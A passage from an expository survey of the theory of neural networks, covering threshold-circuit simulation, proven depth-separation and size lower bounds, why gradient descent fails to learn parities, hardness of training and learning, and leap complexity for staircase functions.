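In the other direction, a threshold circuit can carry out the network's arithmetic in binary. In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) use threshold circuits of depth 3 to multiply two numbers and of depth 2 to add a long list. Applying ReLU only requires checking the sign, so each layer of the network becomes a fixed number of layers in the circuit. They also use a 1997 theorem by Maass to show that the limit on weight precision is unnecessary when the output is a single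 bit.

TC⁰ contains addition, multiplication and division of n-bit numbers, as well as sorting n such numbers. For addition, one hidden layer is enough. Number the places from 0, starting with the lowest, and let cᵢ be the carry into place i. The carry is 1 exactly when

(a₀ + b₀) + 2(a₁ + b₁) + … + 2^(i−1)(aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ₋₁) ≥ 2ⁱ,

so a single threshold gate computes it. The bit of the sum in place i is aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ − 2cᵢ₊₁. For two 64-bit numbers, this takes 128 neurons for the carries and 64 to pass on the values aᵢ + bᵢ. The adder that repeats XOR and AND takes 8,192 neurons in 64 layers, but its weights are small, whereas here the weights and constants reach 2⁶⁴.

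Nobody has proved that any function computable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰, so networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size might be able to find maximum flows for capacities written in binary. Most complexity theorists expect that they can't. Composing n permutations of five objects, which means working out the final order after n shuffles, is a simpler problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of functions that circuits of two-input gates compute in depth proportional to log n. If TC⁰ contains this problem, it contains all of NC¹.

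### Proven bounds for shallow networks on bits

Lower bounds are often proved for Andreev's function. It treats half of its n input bits as a table with 2ᵏ entries and divides the other half into k groups. The parities of the groups form the address of the entry it returns. With n = 8, for example, the table could be 0, 1, 1, 0 and the groups 11 and 10. The parities are 0 and 1, so the address is 01 and the function returns the second entry, 1.

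Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, proved that threshold circuits of depth two need on the order of n^1.5/log³ n gates for this function, whatever their weights. The proof has three steps:

1. Fill the table with a function of k bits that is as hard as possible. By a counting argument, a depth-two circuit for it needs on the order of 2ᵏ/k² gates, which is about n/log² n.
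2. In each group, fix all the bits at random except one. The k remaining bits can still produce every address, so what is left of the circuit must compute the hard function.
3. A gate stays non-constant with probability only on the order of k/√n, because the fixed bits usually push its weighted sum well above or well below the threshold. The original circuit must therefore have had about √n/log n times as many gates as the hard function needs.

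The bound is small in practice. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant ignored, it doesn't exceed n until n is above 600 million. Depth also matters, since Kane and Williams give a depth-three circuit for Andreev's function with O(n) gates.

*Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (Mukherjee and Basu, 2017) applies the same method to networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a threshold gate at the output. After the random fixing, most neurons are either always off, so they can be removed, or always on, so they become affine. However, the available count of functions that small ReLU networks can compute is less precise, so the hard function contributes a factor of only about √n instead of n. The final lower bound is on the order of n^(1−δ) neurons, for any small positive δ.

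Mukherjee and Basu also proved exponential lower bounds on size for networks with up to nearly n^(1/8) layers, but only when the first-layer weights are bounded integers and every first-layer neuron ranks the bit strings in the same order. Without these unusual restrictions, a depth-two threshold circuit of linear size computes the function they used.

Williams (2018), in *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions*, proved larger lower bounds for functions that are harder to compute. For every k, there is a function in NP that no network with one hidden layer of nᵏ ReLU neurons computes exactly. The function may change with k, so this doesn't give a single NP function that needs more than polynomial size. Williams does prove that such functions exist in classes slightly larger than NP, which allow nondeterministic algorithms n^α(n) steps, where α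 grows without limit but can do so arbitrarily slowly. The proof derives these bounds from an algorithm that sums products of up to four neurons over all 2ⁿ inputs faster than trying each input.

For networks of any depth, the known lower bounds are below n. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a bound on the order of n/log n for the inner product modulo 2, which is the parity of the number of places where two strings both have a one. The paper also proves that a network with sigmoid neurons instead of ReLU needs only on the order of √(n log n), so even this bound depends on the activation function.

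| Network | Function | Neurons or gates needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold circuit of depth two (Kane and Williams) | Andreev's function | n^1.5/log³ n |
| One hidden ReLU layer, threshold output (Mukherjee and Basu) | Andreev's function | n^(1−δ) |
| One hidden ReLU layer, exact output (Williams) | For each k, some function in NP | more than nᵏ |
| ReLU network of any depth | Inner product modulo 2 | n/log n |

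### Counting linear pieces

Much stronger bounds are known for real inputs. In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) proved an exponential bound by counting the linear pieces of a function with a single input.

A network with L hidden layers of m neurons each computes a function with at most (2m)ᴸ pieces. The sum of a function with p pieces and one with q pieces has at most p + q pieces. Applying ReLU at most doubles the number, because each straight piece crosses zero at most once. A first-layer neuron applies ReLU to a single straight piece, so its output has at most 2 pieces. Each later layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most 2m, because each of its neurons adds up m functions and applies ReLU. The output adds up m functions once more, which gives the bound.

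Applying the triangle map g ten times gives a function with 1,024 linear pieces, and applying it a hundred times gives one with 2¹⁰⁰. A network that applies g once per layer needs two neurons per layer. A shallower network with L layers of m neurons each can compute the same function only if (2m)ᴸ is at least the number of pieces. For ten applications, a network with one hidden layer needs a separate neuron for each of the 1,023 interior breakpoints.

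| Hidden layers | Width for 10 applications of g | Width for 100 applications of g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1,023 | at least 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 2 | at least 16 | at least 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | at least 2 | at least 524,288 |
| 10 | 2 is enough | at least 512 |
| 100 | 2 is enough | 2 is enough |

Small shallow networks can't approximate the tenfold composition well either. At the 1,024 points 0, 1/1024, …, 1023/1024, the composition alternates between 0 and 1. Suppose another function has t linear pieces and we round its outputs to 0 or 1, with 1/2 rounding up. The function crosses 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so the rounded outputs form at most 2t runs of equal values. Runs of one or two points cover at most 4t points, and at least a third of the outputs in any longer run are wrong, so the function gets at least (1024 − 4t)/3 points wrong. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at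 most 101 pieces, so it gets at least 207 points wrong, while a network with ten layers of two neurons can get them all right.

The example depends on very steep slopes, which reach 1,024 after ten applications. If the triangle were half as high, its output would never pass 1/2, so the next application would only stretch it, and ten applications would still give a single triangle. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage of depth disappears in this example if one measures a network by the size of its weights instead of its number of neurons, because the weights needed grow exponentially at every depth.

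### One hidden layer against two

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that a single extra layer can save exponentially many neurons. Their function is approximately radial, which means that it depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they construct a function and a probability distribution over its inputs such that:

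- a network with two hidden layers and width on the order of d^(19/4) computes the function;
- every network with one hidden layer and width at most c·e^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c, where c > 0 is a constant that doesn't depend on d.

Networks with two hidden layers are well suited to radial functions, which depend only on the input's distance from the origin. The first layer can approximate the square of each input coordinate, the sum of these squares gives the squared distance, and the second layer can then approximate any reasonable function of that sum.

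Each neuron in a single hidden layer varies in only one direction, so Fourier analysis breaks the network's output into waves that all travel along its neurons' directions. Weighting by the input distribution widens each direction into a narrow tube. In d dimensions, the tubes from k neurons cover only about k·e^(−d) of a large sphere. A rapidly oscillating radial function has waves in every direction, so the tubes miss most of it unless k is exponentially large in d.

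The rapid oscillation is essential. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) showed that one hidden layer of polynomial size can approximate a radial function to any fixed accuracy if the function's slope stays below a fixed limit as d grows. The original theorem also used an unusual, heavy-tailed input distribution, but *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (2026) has since proved an exponential separation for certain radial functions under the standard normal distribution.

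### Why separations at greater depth are difficult

Telgarsky's deep network gets deeper as the function becomes more complicated. For a decade, nobody could prove an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower network had two or more hidden layers. Vardi and Shamir partly explained why.

Suppose no polynomial-width network with h hidden layers can approximate a certain target function, but a deeper one with a fixed number of layers can. Vardi and Shamir proved that if h is at least 3, some function must then have a polynomial-size threshold circuit of constant depth but no polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth h − 1. They assume that the target function's values are not too large, most inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and the inputs don't cluster too tightly.

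The proof rebuilds the deeper network around a threshold circuit. The first layer rounds the inputs and converts them to binary, the circuit simulates the original arithmetic, and the output converts the result back into a number. If every constant-depth threshold circuit could be shortened to depth h − 1, the rebuilt network would have only h hidden layers, which contradicts the assumption that no such network exists.

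A separation for ReLU networks would therefore settle an open problem about threshold circuits:

| Hidden layers in the shallower network | Threshold circuits that a larger constant depth would beat |
|---|---|
| 3 | Depth 2, with arbitrary weights |
| 4 | Depth 3 |
| 5 or more | Depth 4 or more |

Proofs of lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth 4 and above face a further obstacle. Razborov and Rudich showed in 1997 that most known lower-bound proofs rely on an easily checked property that many functions have but functions with small circuits lack. Such a property would also distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which have small circuits but should look random to any efficient test. Small threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that researchers believe to be pseudorandom. If they are, no proof of this kind can show that a function has no small threshold circuit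 of depth 4 or more.

The barrier doesn't cover h = 2, but radial functions don't give a depth separation there, because Vardi and Shamir show that networks with two hidden layers approximate them about as efficiently as networks with any larger fixed number of hidden layers.

In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) avoids the barrier by placing the inputs exponentially far from the origin. For every fixed h ≥ 1, Safran constructs a function that a network with h + 1 hidden layers of width on the order of d⁴ can compute exactly. Any network with h hidden layers and width at most 2ᵈ/(2dh) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this function. For d = 50 and h = 3, that width limit is about 3.8 trillion. Scaling the inputs down to an ordinary range would make the function exponentially steep, so the result doesn't settle the question for well-behaved functions.

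Safran also proved a separation for exact computation without the exponential scale. Networks with three hidden layers and polynomial width can compute certain functions exactly, but any network with two hidden layers needs exponentially many first-layer neurons to match them on the unit cube. So although Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough for every piecewise linear function, those layers can be impractically wide.

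### How a limit can disappear

A lower bound applies only to networks that meet its conditions, which may limit size, depth, precision or the number of sequential steps. People often leave out these conditions and say "neural networks cannot compute this function", which can be false for networks outside those limits.

Bounds such as "no polynomial-size network" describe how the required size grows with n, the number of inputs. They don't rule out any network at a particular n unless the constants are known. For 20 input bits, a network with one hidden layer of at most 1,048,576 neurons can compute any function.

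Limits on depth also depend on what each unit can do. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with constant depth and polynomial size can't compute the parity of n bits, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons can, because each neuron can sum all its inputs. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* describes a 2026 OpenAI paper that improved the best known bound for depth-three circuits of AND and OR gates. That bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks either.

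Krishnan and Mossel give a function whose difficulty depends on the precision required. It takes n bits and returns the square root of the product of the primes assigned to the bits that are 1. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the eight outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. No output is a sum of rational multiples of the others. A network's output is a sum of some of its path weights, where a path weight is the product of the weights along one route through the network. To produce 2ⁿ independent values, the network needs at least 2ⁿ paths, so its width raised to the power of its depth must be on the order of 2ⁿ or more. A network of constant width and about n layers achieves this, but a network of constant depth needs exponential width. However, a threshold circuit of constant depth and size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N binary digits of the answer.

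Composing permutations shows the effect of sequential steps. Write each permutation of five objects as a 5 × 5 table of bits with a single 1 in every row and column. Each entry of the composition of p and q is

ReLU(pᵢ₁ + q₁ⱼ − 1) + … + ReLU(pᵢ₅ + q₅ⱼ − 1),

so one composition takes one hidden layer of 125 neurons. A network that composes 1,024 permutations in pairs needs ten hidden layers and 127,875 neurons, and doubling the length of the list adds just one layer. If a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem with polynomially many neurons, as most researchers expect, a number that grows with log n still can.

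A recurrent network, which feeds its output back in as input, can instead reuse the same 125 neurons for each new permutation and handle a list of any length. Telgarsky's triangles work the same way, since applying one small network k times produces the k-fold composition without extra weights. The conjectured limits of TC⁰ apply to a single pass through a network of fixed depth, not to a network that can run for more steps on longer inputs.

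## Why gradient descent can miss a function the network can represent

A ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons can compute the parity of any subset of n bits, but gradient descent often fails to find the weights when n is only moderately large. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) demonstrated this experimentally. The researchers picked a random subset of the n positions, labelled random n-bit strings with the parity of the bits in that subset, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons, more than enough to represent every parity exactly. As n increased, the accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell. At about n = 30, the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

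They explained the failure by proving that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset produced the labels. Their proof applies to every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't remove the problem.

### The parity gradient bound

Let h_S(x) be the parity of the bits of x in the subset S, written as +1 if even and −1 if odd. For two different subsets S and T, the product h_S(x)h_T(x) is the parity of the bits that lie in exactly one of them. This product is +1 on half of all strings and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero and the two parities are uncorrelated.

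Suppose the training loss is the squared error, averaged over all 2ⁿ strings:

L_S(θ) = ½ E[(N(θ, x) − h_S(x))²].

Let u(x) be the gradient of the network's output N(θ, x) with respect to its weights. Then

∇L_S(θ) = E[N(θ, x) u(x)] − E[h_S(x) u(x)].

The first term is the same for every subset, so only the second depends on S. For a single weight, with entry u_j(x), the second term is the correlation between u_j and the parity. The parities are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, so the squares of these correlations over all 2ⁿ subsets sum to at most E[u_j²] by Bessel's inequality, a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

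With two bits, for example, let u_j be 1 on the string 11 and 0 on the other three. Its correlations with the four parities are 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. Their squares add up to 1/4, which is also the average of u_j². Because the squares add up to this average, a function can correlate strongly with only a few parities, though it can correlate weakly with many.

Dividing by the number of subsets and adding up over all the weights gives

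average over S of |∇L_S(θ) − E[N(θ, x) u(x)]|² ≤ U²/2ⁿ,

where U² is the average of |u(x)|². The gradient's variance across subsets is at most this large, since the variance measures distances from the average gradient, and no other fixed vector gives a smaller mean squared distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for a group of classification losses that includes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ) for a label y and an output ŷ, which they used in the experiment.

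For n = 30, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion, so the variance is at most about a billionth of U². The part of the gradient that depends on the subset therefore has a typical length of at most U/32,768, the square root of that bound. A gradient estimated from m random examples has a sampling error of roughly U/√m, so it takes about a billion examples to reduce the error to the size of the useful part. That is about as many examples as there are strings of 30 bits. Enlarging the network can increase U, but even a millionfold increase in U² only makes up for 20 more bits.

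Even over many steps, tiny gradients may not add up to enough to learn the parity. To see why, consider the path that gradient descent takes if every step uses only the term that is the same for all subsets. At each point on this path, at most a fraction 10⁶/2ⁿ of the parities have a gradient that differs from this term by more than U/1000. Suppose each computed gradient can have an error of up to U/1000, in the least helpful direction. Then, for all but a fraction 10⁶T/2ⁿ of the parities, the errors can keep training on this path for T steps. Training then ends at the same network for all of these parities, and that network can match only one of them. For n = 60, training needs more than 500 billion steps before it is guaranteed to succeed on even half the parities.

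The same problem can occur with real-valued inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Shamir about targets that apply a periodic function to v·x, where v is an unknown vector and x comes from a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian. The variance of the gradient across directions of v shrinks exponentially as both the number of inputs and the length of v grow.

### Learning from averages

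The argument about paths is a special case of a theorem that Kearns published in 1998. In his model, a learner submits statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query is a function of an input and its label with values between −1 and 1, and the learner receives the average of that function over the data, to within a tolerance τ. Kearns proved that no such learner can identify every parity with both the number of queries and 1/τ polynomial in n.

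Each entry of a full-batch gradient is an average over the data. If these averages are computed with limited precision, full-batch gradient descent is a statistical query algorithm, so Kearns's theorem applies to it.

A learner that uses single examples can find the subset easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the sᵢ, modulo 2. Suppose that for three bits the string 110 is odd, 011 is odd and 111 is even:

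- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The first and third equations give s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset consists of positions 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination solves such systems efficiently for any n. With 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9 per cent. Averaging over the examples, however, removes nearly all of the information about the subset.

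### A single known parity

The gradient bound averages over all subsets, so it proves nothing about any particular one. If the subset is known, one can write down the weights. Neither the bound nor Kearns's theorem explains why standard networks also fail to learn fixed targets such as the parity of all n bits.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that, in one setting, gradient descent misses a function the network can represent. The network has one hidden ReLU layer and starts from Gaussian random weights, and each gradient step includes some Gaussian noise. The loss is −E[N(θ, x)h_S(x)], where N(θ, x) is the network's output and h_S is the target parity. This loss is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly.

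In this setting, the gradient for a neuron's weights depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether the neuron is on or off. Let k be the number of positions in the subset. If the neuron has equal weights on those positions and zero weights elsewhere, as in the constructed network, the correlation shrinks only like a power of k. But if the weights are Gaussian random and there is no added constant, the mean square of the correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), which for k = 100 is less than 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient is useful near the constructed weights, but random initial weights are almost never near them. The noise then outweighs the gradient, and the weights follow a random walk. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the loss very probably stays within e^(−k/18) of zero unless the number of steps or some other training parameter is exponential in k.

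The constants are too large for the theorem to explain the failure at 30 bits. With 2,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons, 10,000 steps, and starting weights and noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem applies only if the subset has at least 1,824 positions. Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result for squared error, but only for a network with a single neuron. The cases of squared error with a full hidden layer and of ordinary stochastic gradient descent remain open, though they conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad range of architectures.

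The starting weights matter too. Shoshani and Shamir note that a network with a bump-shaped activation function and specially chosen integers as starting weights can make some progress on parity.

### Batch size and precision

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon point out that the gradient bound doesn't rule out learning the parity with stochastic gradient descent. A gradient computed from one example depends on that example's label, and a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from a list of such gradients. They also prove that stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm.

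Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, extended this to larger batches. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and ρ the precision, so that training limits each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. They proved that:

- if bρ < 1/8, stochastic gradient descent can simulate any learner that works from examples;
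- if bρ² is larger than a certain logarithmic factor, it is no more powerful than statistical queries.

When ρ = 1/1024, stochastic gradient descent with batches of fewer than 128 examples can simulate any learner. The statistical query limit applies only to batches well above a million. The theorems don't cover the batch sizes in between.

The simulation recovers single examples from averages. In a batch of four, the share of examples with a given property must be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If a measured share of 0.27 is off by less than 0.125, exactly one example has the property. The learner specifies more and more leading bits until exactly one example in a batch matches them, then reads that example's remaining bits from other averages over the same batch. Once it has enough examples, it can run Gaussian elimination.

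This kind of training needs an unusual network whose starting weights encode the learning algorithm, which the gradient steps then carry out. Its activation function has five linear pieces, though ReLU also works if some weights stay fixed during training. The theorem therefore shows that stochastic gradient descent succeeds with some network and some choice of starting weights, but gives no reason to expect the same from a standard network with random starting weights.

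This limits what Kearns's theorem can explain about ordinary training. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number just below 1 has a precision of about 2⁻²⁴, so bρ stays below 1/8 for batches of up to about two million examples. If a standard network trained on small batches fails to learn a 30-bit parity, the statistical query limit does not prove that it had to fail. The evidence on small-batch training is mainly experimental.

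### NP-hardness of fitting small networks

Gaussian elimination finds parities that gradient descent misses, but some training problems are hard for every algorithm. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that add or subtract the outputs of k ReLU neurons without bias terms. The task is to find the weights that minimize squared error on a given list of examples.

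The difficulty of fitting a single ReLU neuron depends on whether any weights fit the data perfectly. If some do, they must satisfy w·x = y for every example with a positive label y and w·x ≤ 0 for every example with label zero. These conditions form a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. If no weights fit perfectly, finding the best ones is NP-hard, and so is finding weights whose error is within even a large factor of the smallest possible.

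With two or more neurons, the problem is NP-hard even if a perfect fit exists. A label of 5 may now come from either neuron or from both, and the number of ways to divide the examples between the neurons grows exponentially.

These results apply to worst-case training sets and require a solution with exactly k neurons. People often train networks with many more neurons than the target needs, which the theorem doesn't cover. An approximate solution can also be much easier to find. If the inputs, weights and labels are bounded, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within ε of the smallest error in time 2^O(k⁵/ε²) multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of inputs and examples, which is polynomial time for fixed k and ε.

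### Networks that hide a secret

Some hardness results hold even when the learner can return any function that predicts well, whatever its form. They show that an efficient learner could break a cryptographic scheme.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves a hardness result for learning from standard normal inputs and noise-free labels produced by an unknown ReLU network with two hidden layers. The proof relies on a problem called Learning with Rounding. Someone holds a secret list of integers s and publishes random lists a, each with a·s modulo q, rounded to a coarser scale. The task is to distinguish these rounded values from random numbers. A ReLU network of polynomial size can compute them if its weights contain s, so a learner that could predict the network's output could also distinguish the rounded values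 from random numbers.

The original problem has discrete inputs, but the proof must transfer it to normally distributed ones, so the network uses only the sign of each input. A continuous function can't compute the sign exactly near zero, so the network suppresses its output whenever an input is too close to zero.

Chen and colleagues also proved a bound on statistical queries that needs no cryptographic assumption. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) then showed that learning is hard even with one hidden layer if the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. In that case, even predicting slightly better than a constant is hard.

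| Target network, with normally distributed inputs | Learners that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, slightly noisy labels (Li and colleagues) | All polynomial-time algorithms | Approximating the shortest vector in a lattice is hard, even for quantum computers |
| Two hidden layers, exact labels (Chen and colleagues) | Efficient statistical query algorithms | None |
| Two hidden layers, exact labels (Chen and colleagues) | All polynomial-time algorithms | Learning with Rounding is hard |
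| A larger fixed number of layers, learner chooses the inputs (Chen and colleagues) | All polynomial-time algorithms | One of two standard cryptographic assumptions |

Such theorems don't imply that useful networks are impossible to train. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about a related result for threshold networks, which shows only that efficient learning needs some assumption about the data. The results of Chen and colleagues show that assuming normally distributed inputs, which are about as simple as possible, is not enough, so any guarantee must also restrict the target function. A network that labels photographs has no obvious reason to contain a secret key, but nobody has a general test for whether a practical target is easy to learn.

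### A necessary condition for gradient descent

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) identifies a property that a target must have for gradient descent to learn it. With labels of ±1 and the hinge loss, a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of exactly 1. A family of networks weakly approximates a sequence of targets if, for some polynomial p, it contains a network that does slightly better than this on the nth target, with a loss of at most 1 − 1/p(n).

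Their theorem concerns inputs spread uniformly over the unit cube. If networks with two hidden layers, up to a certain width, can't even weakly approximate the targets, then gradient descent on a network of polynomial size barely changes the loss in polynomially many steps. This holds at any depth, as long as the network starts from standard random weights.

Gradient descent can fail to learn Telgarsky's triangle function because the gradient is almost zero at the start of training. Let f be the triangle map applied ten times, rescaled to run between −1 and 1. Moving x by 1/1024 reverses the sign of f. The network's output is usually small at first, so the hinge loss is linear and its gradient is −E[f(x)u(x)], where u(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the network's parameters. If no entry of u(x) has a slope above K, each entry changes by at most K/1024 over that distance,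 so the contributions of neighbouring stretches nearly cancel. Each entry of the loss gradient is then at most K/4096 in size. With 50 applications of the triangle map, the bound is K/2⁵², so gradient descent barely moves, although 50 layers of two neurons can compute the function exactly.

A shallow network can also approximate a smooth u(x). So a target that has no noticeable correlation with any function a shallow network can approximate has none with the gradient either. Malach and colleagues conclude that essentially no target can be learned efficiently if shallow networks can't even weakly approximate it, even if a deeper network can represent it. Extra layers can still help turn a rough approximation into an accurate one.

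The width allowed for the shallow networks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem is informative for one input, but for 20 inputs the allowed width is so large that nearly every ordinary target passes the test.

A network with one hidden layer can compute parity exactly, yet gradient descent fails to learn it. Malach and colleagues show that statistical query algorithms can efficiently learn a class of targets if and only if some kernel method weakly approximates the class. A kernel method uses a fixed set of features and learns only how to weight them. Parities don't meet this condition because any feature set of manageable size is almost uncorrelated with most of them.

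### Flat saddle points in a surrogate model

These arguments don't show what the loss looks like near the weights where training stalls. Training may have reached a bad local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* shows that a model can represent hard targets such as parity without having bad local minima of the usual kind.

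The paper studies tree tensor networks instead of ReLU networks. Each node holds a table of trainable numbers and combines its inputs by multiplication and addition, so that its output is linear in each input separately. Each bit enters as the pair (1, 0) or (0, 1). A node with two inputs can compute XOR with a table of eight zeros and ones, so a tree of 31 such nodes, with 248 numbers, can compute the parity of 32 bits.

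The main theorem assumes that the tree can represent the target exactly and that the loss is the squared error over all inputs. It concerns minimum-norm points, which are weights with the smallest sum of squares among all weights that compute the same function. Every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point has zero loss. From any other weights with nonzero loss, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. If gradient descent took infinitely small steps, weights that started at a minimum-norm point would remain at such points.

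Training can still slow down at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction leads downhill. One such point has every number in the parity tree equal to 1/2, so the network gives odd and even equal weight for every input. Moving the weights a small distance r from this point lowers the loss by at most C·r^(n/2+1), for some constant C that may depend on n. For n = 32 and r = 0.1, this bound is C·10⁻¹⁷. At an ordinary saddle, the drop is proportional to r².

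The exponent comes from the structure of parity. The tree has n/2 nodes that read input bits, two bits each. If one of these nodes gives the same output for all its inputs, the tree's output ignores two bits and is uncorrelated with parity. All n/2 nodes must therefore change before the loss can fall. The root must change too, because at the saddle it doesn't distinguish odd from even. The drop in loss is therefore a product of n/2 + 1 small changes.

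This result is about tree tensor networks, a surrogate that shares some features of neural networks but is simpler and easier to analyse. They have no ReLU and use each input bit only once. They suit this question better than deep linear networks, a more common surrogate, which can't represent parity. But ReLU networks can have bad local minima, such as w = −1 for the one-neuron network ReLU(wx) when it has to match ReLU(x) on positive inputs. The paper also shows that tensor networks can have bad local minima when its assumptions don't hold. It proves that the flat saddle exists and could slow training, but not that gradient descent on parity passes near it.

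### Signs of this failure in a training run

A flat loss curve can also result from a programming error or a poor step size. Some checks help to tell these apart from a target that gives gradient descent almost no information:

- **Load the constructed weights.** If they give zero loss in the same code, the architecture and the data are correct, and the problem lies in the search for weights.
- **Compare the loss with that of a constant output.** For balanced labels of ±1, a network that has learned nothing has about 50 per cent accuracy, and an output of 0 gives a hinge loss of 1. Use fresh examples, because a large network can memorise a small training set and still be guessing on new inputs.
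- **Vary the input length.** Train with the same settings on 5, 10, 15 and 20 bits. If the number of steps needed grows by a roughly constant factor with each added bit, a wider network is unlikely to help for long.
- **Change the target.** Compute the gradient on a large batch, then relabel the same inputs with a different parity and compute it again. If the two gradients differ no more than gradients from two separate batches with the original labels, the batch shows no detectable signal about the target.
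- **Measure how far the weights move.** Under a steady gradient, the distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. In a random walk it grows with the square root, so 100 times as many steps take the weights only about ten times as far.

Dead neurons, which output zero on every training input, can also produce a flat loss. The gradient for their incoming weights is exactly zero, whereas in a parity run the gradient is usually nonzero but unrelated to the target. A long plateau doesn't prove that training will fail, because a network can stay at chance accuracy for many steps before it learns a parity of only a few bits.

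## What lets training find the algorithm

Gradient descent gets almost no information about a parity of 30 hidden bits, but it can learn a parity of three or four bits with ordinary settings. The choice of labels, width, starting weights and input encoding can change the chance of success. Some choices also supply part of the algorithm, which limits what we can conclude about training from a successful run.

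### Leap complexity

Write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one. The parity of a set of bits is then their product, and every function of n bits is a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way. The majority of three bits, for instance, is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) uses this sum to define the leap of a function. For any ordering of the products with nonzero weights, we can count the bits in each product that appear in no earlier one. The leap is the smallest value that the largest of these counts can take across all orderings.

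The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each product adds one new bit. Functions of this kind are called staircases. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3, because its single term introduces all three bits at once. The majority of three bits has leap 1.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step needs about n^(L−1) steps for a function of leap L, and about n steps if L = 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

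| Target, among n input bits | Leap | Steps | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂…x₈ | 4 | n³ | 1 million |
| x₁x₂…x₈ | 8 | n⁷ | 10¹⁴ |

Early in training, the gradient is much weaker for a target like x₁x₂x₃ than for one that contains x₁ by itself. For a neuron σ(w·x) with n inputs, a smooth activation function σ and starting weights of size about 1/√n, a target containing x₁ by itself adds the average of σ′(w·x) to the gradient for w₁. This average doesn't shrink as n grows. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, the gradient for w₁ is the average of x₂x₃σ′(w·x), which is roughly proportional to w₂w₃ and so to 1/n. For n = 100, the signal is about a hundredth as strong, and it takes about 100² examples to average out the noise to that level.

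In the staircase, w₁ grows first. Once it is large, the product x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, so w₂ grows too, and then x₁x₂x₃ does the same for w₃. The loss falls in stages, with a plateau before each one. Abbe and colleagues trained a simulated network with 100 inputs and 300 sigmoid neurons on the sum of the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the four products one after another, after roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps.

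Some useful functions have a low leap even though they involve many bits. Suppose a₁a₀ and b₁b₀ are the last two bits of two binary numbers. The second-lowest bit of their sum is

a₁b₁(1 + a₀ + b₀ − a₀b₀)/2,

where the bracket, divided by 2, is the carry. The product a₁b₁ adds two bits, and the others add one each or none, so the leap is 2. The conjecture predicts about n steps, compared with n³ for the parity of the same four bits.

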